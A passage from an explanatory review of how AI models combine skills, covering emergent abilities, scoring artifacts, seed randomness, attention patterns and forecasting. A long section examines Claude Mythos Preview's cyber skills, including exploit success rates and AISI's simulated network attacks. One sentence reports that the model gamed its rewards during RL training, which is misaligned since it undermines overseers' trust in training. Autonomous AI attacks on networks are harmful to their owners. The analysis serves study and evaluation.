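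This is the study's clearest case of an untrained combination, because a company can check which robots it used to record laundry folding far more easily than it can search all its recordings for a particular movement.

Another test separates the new ability from general improvement. The company's 2025 models, π0.5 and π0.6, also succeeded on plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better than they did when told to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. It did better still with the generated pictures. The pictures were critical for success when the researchers asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task its training recordings showed only in reverse.

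The model needed more help with longer tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from that request alone, but it could when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The person chose which skill came next, which is routing in Kong and colleagues' sense. Ai and colleagues then trained a separate planning model on these instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the person had. This training gave the system examples of the whole sequence, though only in words.

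Varied data seems important for tasks a robot model has never practised. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the widest variety of tasks, the model became much worse at short unpractised tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Removing a random 20% did far less harm, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the only cause. They made this comparison only on unpractised tasks, and it doesn't show whether the varied data also helped with familiar ones.

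The model often succeeds over 90% of the time on tasks it has practised, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because the recordings may include similar actions under another label or as part of another task. Appliances like the air fryer did appear in some of the videos and outside datasets. They argue that remixing familiar behaviours is the essence of compositional generalization. That is fair if the recordings contain only the pieces, but if they contain the whole task under a different label, the model may just be repeating it.

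## Why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Most of the experiments so far held a model's size fixed and varied its training. Reports of surprising abilities often come instead from researchers testing models of increasing size and finding that only the largest can do a particular task.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They pointed out that, by this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. By contrast, Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, note that the basic skill of predicting text improves with scale along a trend that holds across more than seven orders of magnitude.

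In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei describes an early example: chain-of-thought prompting helps substantially only once models reach a certain size. Adding numbers with several digits became another standard example. Current models do both easily, but researchers still disagree about why such abilities seemed to appear so suddenly. The smaller models may have lacked a component skill, had the components but failed to combine them, or made progress that the test didn't detect.

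### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how they are measured. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right, which can make steady progress look like a jump.

The answer to 48,217,306 + 36,945,128 is 85,162,434, which has eight digits. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁸.

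| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 2% |
| 70% | 5.6 | 6% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 17% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 43% |
| 99% | 7.9 | 92% |

If each row is a larger model than the one above, the number of correct digits rises steadily while the share of fully correct sums jumps. Taking logarithms also removes the jump, because log(p⁸) is 8 × log p, where p is the chance of getting each digit right.

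The usual reply is that people need the whole sum to be correct, so for them the ability does arrive late. Counting correct digits is more useful to someone who wants early warning of the ability.

Partial credit can also hide a missing skill. A model that adds each column correctly but never carries would answer 74,152,424. Four of its eight digits are right, so it seems halfway there by the digit count. If it then learns to carry, its score jumps on both measures. Smooth scores therefore don't prove that a model already has every component skill, and a jump on a smooth measure suggests that the scoring method isn't the only cause.

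Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. Another exception is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Practice with the kind of question on the test

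*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) attributes the jump in MMLU scores to what the models had been trained on. The paper distinguishes training on the test's own questions, which is cheating, from training on the same kind of task. Developers do the latter openly, for example by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining.

Researchers compared 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more, and the gap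 between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests.

To describe the jump itself, they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + r,

with an extra term for newer models. A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, a model only guesses. Above it, accuracy grows steadily with the logarithm of C. After the fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise in much smaller models, and the more a model had trained on the task, the less of a jump remained.

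On ARC, a test of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model normally answers by picking the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage over older ones in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the answers listed, the newer models outperformed the older ones. The difference therefore seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions, and probably not from memorized answers.

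On this reading, MMLU is a combined task because it requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in the expected form. A model with only the knowledge scores no better than guessing. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in that form, so the higher score comes at least partly from eliciting knowledge it already had.

The case is weaker for mathematics. A small model that improves after training on 600,000 problems may have learned some of the mathematics from them, so its new score doesn't show what it could do before. The adjustment also makes untrained combinations harder to study, because it trains the models on the kind of task they might have managed without practice. The adjustment explains why the jump moves, but not why large models can sometimes do without the extra training.

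### The same model trained many times

Researchers usually train one model of each size, but training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to a different result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied how much the seed matters, and one of their experiments used MMLU.

In one experiment, researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They made 80 of these copies and trained each one further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. One group still scored near zero, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing, and some copies in that second group did better by combining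 the answer format with knowledge. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better.

Model size had a similar effect. With 10% questions in the data, all copies of a model three times as large reached at least about the guessing level. So the smaller model could learn the format from this data, but did so only in some runs.

The copies shared most of their weights, so this is a limited test of randomness. In another experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. Only the length was new, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining different skills, but it clearly shows how seeds affect a jump. At many sizes, the runs again split into a group that succeeded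 and a group that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Training only one model of each size can be misleading. Suppose four models of increasing size have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill. If a researcher trains each one once, there is a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, even though the underlying chances rise steadily. The jump could appear at the second, third or fourth model. There is also a 25% chance that some model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

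Models still had to reach a minimum size to do the longer sums. Models with one layer never managed them, however wide they were, although they did the shorter sums perfectly. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who did only one run per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

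All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the two groups. For the sums, Zhao, Qin and colleagues also recorded the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly but still reflects that one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The runs stayed in separate groups. On MMLU, the loss showed groups that were not visible in accuracy.

An ability may appear at a threshold of training loss instead of a particular size. A small model trained for long enough would then gain the ability once it predicted text as well as a larger model that has it, which would explain why both size and extra data help. But if loss alone determined abilities, models with the same loss should have the same abilities, and the 80 copies of Qwen didn't. Their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, while their MMLU results split into two. A low loss may therefore make an ability likely without guaranteeing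 it. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) describes the same mismatch in other language models, whose abilities varied greatly between seeds even though models of the same size had similar losses.

### Attention patterns that models find abruptly

That article accompanies *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. The study used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved versions from each training run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

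In one task, the model reads a string of numbers, then most of the same string again, and must supply the last number. All ten runs learned this at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In one 143,000-step run of a model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 60% between two versions saved 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a smooth measure, so the scoring can't have caused the jump.

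The jump comes from a change in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens affect each new one. Suppose the model reads "1 7 4 9 1 7 4" and must continue with 9. One head can link each number to the one before it, which records that 9 came after 4. A second head can then use the final 4 to find the number that followed the earlier 4, and copy it. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention fairly evenly. Afterwards, the first attended to the previous token and the second to the number to copy.

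To test whether this mattered, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first version that could do the task into the version saved just before it, and changed nothing else. Copying patterns from the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version could already do much of the remaining computation but didn't yet attend to the right places.

Similar jumps appeared in three more tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them received something.

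The tests covered elementary abilities in small models. The main tests also used a single example of each task, and different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. Average performance over many examples could therefore rise more gradually than performance on any single example.

Artificial tasks helped explain why the right pattern is hard to find. In one, each output bit depended on whether a fixed set of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the model had to discover which bits belonged to the set. With 16 input bits, there are 560 possible sets of three and 12,870 of eight. With 32, there are about 601 million sets of sixteen. Small transformers learned every version with 8 input bits and struggled with medium-sized sets at 16. At 32, they learned little beyond the simplest patterns in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention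 towards the correct bits, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000.

More heads usually helped, and the researchers suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern on its own. Suppose each has a 5% chance of finding a particular pattern by the end of training, and a task needs two patterns. With H heads, the chance of finding both is roughly

(1 − 0.95ᴴ)².

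This is 11% with 8 heads and 65% with 32. These numbers only illustrate how a larger model could learn the same task more reliably from the same data, because real heads don't search independently and a pattern may be useful only in some layers.

An earlier stage of training may also shorten the search. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial data before ordinary text, much as Shinnick and colleagues did with their stack task. These models tended to learn some kinds of repetition earlier but showed no consistent benefit for numbered lists. The evidence is weak because the study used only four seeds and results varied so much between runs.

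### The order in which abilities appear

The order in which a model learns skills might be predictable, even if the exact timing isn't. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an "implicit curriculum". Pretraining text isn't ordered like a school course, but they expect models to learn skills in a similar order, with combined tasks after their components.

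Researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks chained such operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and reversing it to get "olleh". The prompts included solved examples, which demonstrated the combination before the model attempted it.

The researchers ran these tests on about 20 saved versions of each model. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers counted a task as learned once a saved version scored above 80%. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changes between capital and small letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. They learned harder reasoning and many combined tasks last.

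The rank correlation between two models is 1 when they learn the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. But in further comparisons between 36 pairs, the agreement depended on what counted as learning a task.

| When a task counts as learned | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
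| At 80% accuracy, in three saved versions in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| At half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| At 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu, Sun and colleagues point out that a model can reach half of its best score and still be bad at the task. If reaching half counts as learning, a model whose best score is 10% learns the task at 5%. They prefer fixed thresholds because these mark the point where a model can do the task.

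Using fixed thresholds is reasonable, but it also makes agreement between models easier to achieve. All the tasks a model never learned tie for last place, so two models count as agreeing on any task they both fail. The models may largely share a ranking of tasks by difficulty and match less closely on when each task starts to improve.

### What to make of 54 out of 76

Liu, Sun and colleagues report that 54 of 76 combined tasks appeared no earlier than their components. Another 19 appeared before one component, and three appeared before both. The paper lists only 38 combined tasks and doesn't explain how the count reaches 76.

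If a combined task and its two components appeared in random order, without ties, the combined task would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases, and first equally often. It actually came last in 54 cases and first in 3.

The way the tasks were counted makes this result more likely, though. Ties count as "no earlier", and the paper's rules would also put a combined task that the model never learned in that category. Twelve of the 38 combined tasks end by reversing a word, and scores on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

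The threshold has a similar effect. Under the product rule, a model must reach about 89% on each of two components to reach 80% on the combination, so even two unrelated skills would pass the threshold before a task that needs both. The 54 cases fit the hypothesis, but they can't show that a model builds the combined skill out of the separate ones.

The other 22 are more puzzling, because a model shouldn't be able to do a combined task reliably while it often fails at a part of it. In the task list, all three cases in which the combination came first involve finding a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions ask for the first letter of a single word, so the supposed component may just be the harder task.

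Other combined tasks have shortcuts. Reversing "Afghanistan" and taking the first letter gives "n", which is also the last letter of the original word. A model could get the right answer before it learned to reverse words. Pruthi and colleagues found that many apparent successes in small models came from the same kind of equivalence. A model may also have learned "RUNNING" directly from headlines, without forming "running" and then capitalizing it.

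Some reversals may be noise. The capitalization test has only 26 items, one for each letter, so 20 correct answers fall short of the 80% threshold and 21 exceed it. A single lucky or unlucky answer could therefore move the recorded date of learning to an earlier or later version. Requiring a stable score over several versions would reduce this problem.

Models may also actually learn to use some skills within familiar combinations before they can use them alone, because ordinary text rarely presents skills in isolation. The counts don't distinguish this from the other explanations. Researchers could do so by testing components and combinations on the same words, removing tasks with shortcuts, and repeating the count at several thresholds.

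Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a model's learning curve on a combined task without testing it on that task during training. They represented each task by the model's average internal state, or the average output of certain attention heads, just before it answered correctly. They then estimated the combined task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar representations. Across 26 combined tasks, the estimates captured 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

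The method needs some correct answers to the combined task to represent it, so it can't forecast an ability that doesn't exist yet. When the calculation left out other combined tasks and used only simple ones, the method often still got the shape of a curve roughly right, but its average error in accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. Combined tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack. This could be the skill of combining (the factor c in the repaired product rule), or a common format or level of difficulty.

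### Which explanations concern combining

The explanations differ in what they imply about the smaller models.

| Explanation for a jump | Mainly concerns | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Measurement | Partial scores rise smoothly with size |
| Too little practice with the test's format | Measurement and combination | Practice on other tests in that format moves the jump to smaller models |
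| Chance differences between runs | Measurement, when one run represents a size | Several runs of one size split into successes and failures |
| One component arrives late | Combination | That component's own score jumps at the same time |
| The model learns to combine skills it already has | Combination | The components were already good, but the combined score was far below their product |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same jump. In the long addition example, a model might improve steadily at adding columns but learn to carry suddenly, in some runs but not others. If the researcher trains one model per size and counts only perfect sums, the scoring and chance differences between runs will both affect the model size at which the jump seems to occur, even though the ability to carry is real.

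Only the explanation in the last row treats combining skills as the obstacle. Experiments in which models needed practice at chaining skills support it. Lubana and colleagues' percolation model also supports it but gives a different account, in which skills stay separate until enough training examples connect them. Most studies of growing language models can't test this explanation because they report a score for the combined task without separate scores for the skills it requires.

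Attention patterns don't fit neatly into one row. If copying a string counts as one skill, Baherwani and colleagues observed a component arriving late. If linking each number to the previous one and finding the number to copy count as separate skills, they observed a combination forming inside the network. So whether a jump looks like a new skill or a combination of existing ones can depend on what we call a component.

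Repeated runs could separate chance from the other explanations, but training a large model many times is too expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues used small models and partly reset ones for this reason. For the largest models, people usually see only one run, so they can't tell how often the same training would produce the same ability.

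## A reported case in a frontier model: cyber skill from coding and reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its new model Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks, or exploits. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave it only to selected partners, for defensive use.

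In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity skills, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy here means working through a long task without human help. If they are right, this is a prominent case of a model combining general skills into a specialised one that its developer wasn't aiming for.

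In one test, models had to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, almost all of its 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences.

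Another test used about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

Some people have repeated Anthropic's claim in a stronger form. For example, the news summary *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's claim was only about what it was trying to teach, so it could still have trained the model to find and repair security flaws, or included some security problems in a large set of programming tasks. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements make a model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

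The wording also doesn't rule out relevant text in the pretraining data. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on data from the public web, which has many explanations of past attacks. The training data therefore almost certainly included examples of people combining programming and reasoning to break into software, so the model's skill is probably not an untrained combination in the strict sense.

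Carlini and colleagues asked the model to look for flaws that nobody had reported, and it found thousands that they consider serious, as well as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model can't have memorised these flaws, but its training may still have included practice at finding similar ones.

### Measurements from outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a large improvement. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

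These puzzles test skills in isolation. To test whether models can chain them, AISI built simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long series of linked steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI also tested early versions of Claude Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic announced in June, for that model's *System Card* (2026).

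| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos 5, early versions | 6 of 10 attempts | Never |

AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

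AISI also tracks the length of security tasks, measured in expert working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI couldn't measure exactly how far. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

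In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

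Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase may only reflect more searching. On curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

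The improvement seems to lie in turning flaws into working exploits, which earlier models rarely managed even though they could already find many flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, often gained partial control on the Firefox test but completed an exploit in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have learned a component skill that the other models lacked, such as turning partial control into full control, or it may have been better at linking skills they already had. The overall success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

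### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

"The Last Ones" shows how much a small improvement on each step can raise the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, success on each is independent of the others, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the chance of completing each step is p, the chance of completing the whole attack is p³².

- For 3 successes in 10, p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%.
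- For 6 successes in 10, p = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%.

A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore be enough to double the completion rate.

None of the assumptions is true. A model that fails at a step can try again until it uses up its budget of 100 million tokens, so p is the chance that it eventually gets past a step. The steps also depend on one another, since an attacker may need information from one machine to enter the next, and missing it could make several later steps fail.

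The steps also differ in difficulty. AISI's third network, "Doing Life", has 23 steps and some basic defences. By June 2026, no model had completed it, although the best attempts reached step 21. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that often got that far should usually complete the rest. A few difficult steps seem to account for the failures, and a model that learned to do them could suddenly start completing the whole attack.

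The average number of completed steps provides another check. With p at 96.3%, the average would be

p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p),

which is about 18 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. That is what one would expect if failures tended to come late in the attack, but with only ten attempts the difference could be chance. Even the apparent improvement from 3 to 6 successes is uncertain. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap at least that large.

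The calculation still helps judge how surprising the first complete attack was. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which gives a p of about 95.3%. For Mythos Preview, the average of 22 steps gives 97.6%, while its completion rate gives 96.3%. On either estimate, the models differ by only about one or two percentage points per step. Slightly greater reliability at each step could have been enough to produce the first complete attack, so the attack doesn't by itself show that Mythos Preview had gained a new ability to combine skills.

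### Did the model practise on security tasks?

Mythos Preview's cyber skill may instead have come from Anthropic using RL to train it directly on security tasks. This is speculation by outsiders, but it is plausible. Security suits RL well because a program can check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic also already had security exercises for its safety tests, which it could have turned into training tasks. Because the model could already program, it would have solved some of these tasks early on, giving RL the first successes it needs.

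The model's uneven gains also support this explanation. They were largest in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. Larger pretraining runs tend to improve a model broadly, while RL on a particular kind of task tends to concentrate gains in a narrow area.

But the 32-step calculation weakens this argument. An exploit requires many steps in a row to succeed, so a modest general improvement could raise scores much more on security tests than on tests with shorter tasks. Opus 4.6 also had a success rate near zero at writing exploits without help, which left a lot of room to improve.

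There is also some evidence of general improvement. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into an index of overall ability, and with Mythos Preview this index began to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, which it hasn't described publicly. This evidence supports Carlini and colleagues' account, although few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. If the index includes many security tests, the argument is also partly circular, because better cyber skill would itself raise the index.

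Epoch AI measured how many months ahead of trend the model was in security, and the same measurement for programming and reasoning would help. Similar leads in all three would favour the general explanation. A much larger lead in security, after accounting for the effect of long chains, would make targeted training more likely.

Supporters of the rival explanation also expect that smaller open models could reach similar security skills within about a year if developers trained them directly for those skills. That would show that direct training can produce such skills, but not that Anthropic used it.

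The two explanations may also overlap. If Anthropic used RL to teach the model to repair security flaws, its staff could truthfully say they hadn't explicitly trained it to attack, and the model would still have had a lot of relevant practice.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's later publications don't resolve the question. Its system card for Mythos Preview describes the training data only as a mixture of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and adds that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The June card for Mythos 5 describes that model's training in nearly the same words. The card's security chapter explains how Anthropic trained separate filters to block harmful requests, but doesn't mention training the model itself in security.

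Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives more detail about RL but doesn't specify whether any of the tasks in Mythos Preview's training involved security. In February, the company discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it stopped changing its RL tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

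Comparing Mythos Preview with other Claude models doesn't help much either, because their training differed in several ways at once. In a later analysis of security incidents, Anthropic noted that an early version of Opus 4.6 had trained on a "significantly different environment mix", meaning a different set of RL tasks. Opus 4.7 is an even worse comparison, because Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing its security skills during training.

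### What would settle the question

The most convincing test would train two copies of Mythos Preview from a version saved before RL. One would get the original RL tasks, and the other would get the same amount of training with every security-related task removed, including those about repairing flaws. If the second copy could write exploits almost as well as the first, practice on security tasks during RL could not explain most of the jump. This would be very expensive at full scale, but Anthropic could use a smaller model or repeat only part of the training.

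An easier option would be to publish the number of RL tasks of each type, along with security, programming and reasoning scores for versions saved during training. If programming and reasoning scores rose first, and security scores followed before the model had trained on any security tasks, that would support Anthropic's account. A sharp rise in security scores alone, soon after security tasks entered the training, would support the rival account. AISI has already tested two versions of Mythos Preview, so a description of the tasks used to train the model between them would be a useful start.

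Anthropic wouldn't have to make all of this public. It gave outside reviewers extra details about the research advances behind Mythos Preview, and could also let them inspect the list of RL tasks. They could then report whether the list included security tasks, and roughly how many, without revealing the tasks.

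## Predicting and testing for combinations nobody trained

Developers can try to predict whether a model will combine two skills by studying smaller or earlier models, or they can test the finished model. Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have improved a lot, but they predict each score as a whole, without separating a model's component skills from its ability to combine them.

### Forecasts from compute and loss

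The standard forecast has two steps. A developer trains several small models and fits a curve to show how their loss falls as they use more computation. A second curve links the loss to the score on a task, for example

score = a + b × e^(−c × loss),

where a, b and c are constants. The first curve gives a large model's expected loss, and the second turns that loss into an expected score.

The second step is the weaker one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

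*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how far off such forecasts can be. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps. Predictions from loss were off by 5.9 percentage points on average, and predictions from the amount of training by 5.5.

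*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the score histories of public models instead of using a fixed formula. The network also uses the losses on individual tokens, which an average would hide. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual curves.

Small errors in forecasting each skill compound when a task needs several skills. If a developer forecasts 90% for each of five skills and the true figure is 87.6%, the product rule gives 59% instead of 52%. Both results assume that the model combines its skills perfectly, an assumption that failed badly in the biography experiment.

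### Forecasts from public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses about 100 public models instead of training a new series. It describes each model by a few underlying abilities and assumes that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. An S-shaped curve links the abilities to performance on harder tasks. The paper reports that scores on simpler tests could precisely predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps.

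Of the forecasting methods here, this one comes closest to predicting performance on a combined task from scores on its components. But developers trained these models broadly, so the models probably got more practice at combining skills as they improved at each one. A model trained on A and then only on B might have the same component scores and still fall well below the curve.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score developers can reach after fine-tuning and RL, given the computation used in pretraining. From thousands of public models, they estimate a line that 98% of models should not exceed:

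q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz).

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ calculations, the line is at 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted the line to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. The share of models below the line differed from the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. For example, 4.2% of the later models could have exceeded the line instead of the intended 2%. Because this error measures the share of models, the forecast scores themselves could be off by more than 2.2 points. The researchers checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they tested whether the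 line stays valid over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

The line stayed accurate on four of six benchmarks, but on mathematics it kept rising, as newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. A forecast based only on pretraining compute could likewise miss a combination of skills that appears because of a new fine-tuning stage.

### When every small model fails

A curve has nothing to extrapolate if all the small models score near zero, which is common on combined tasks. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with this by fine-tuning small models on the task. The extra practice lets an ability appear in weaker models, and the effect depends on the number of examples, D. They describe the point at which the ability appears by

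E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose the ability appears once pretraining loss falls to 2.4 in models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, to 2.3 with 1,000, and to 2.2 with 100. The pattern then predicts 2.1 for a model that sees only ten examples in its prompt.

For a combined task, this would mean training the small models on the combination itself. The method could then estimate how good a model must be to combine two skills after very little practice. It can't give an estimate for zero practice, because log(0) is undefined.

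Patel and colleagues look for progress that a score of zero hides. They give the model a solution written by an expert and record, at every token, how well the model predicted what came next. One measure is whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. If m_t is the result at token t and w_t is a weight for that token's importance, the overall measure is

Φ = Σ(w_t × m_t) / Σw_t.

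Ten measures and eight sets of weights give 80 versions of Φ. In the OLMo-3-7B test, forecasts from these measures missed by 2.4 points on average, less than half the error of the usual methods, but they were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On one science test, the new forecast was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss.

Patel and colleagues also used these measures to rank 18 models on six harder reasoning tests. When they held back two tests at a time, the rank correlation with the models' true scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

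The expert's text supplies every earlier step, so a model can do well on these measures and still be unable to find the right sequence of steps alone. This matters for combined tasks, where the hard part is often choosing what to do next.

### Forecasting with hints

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a test easier until small models begin to succeed. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or have a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models need less help to reach the same score.

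They fit a single formula to both:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

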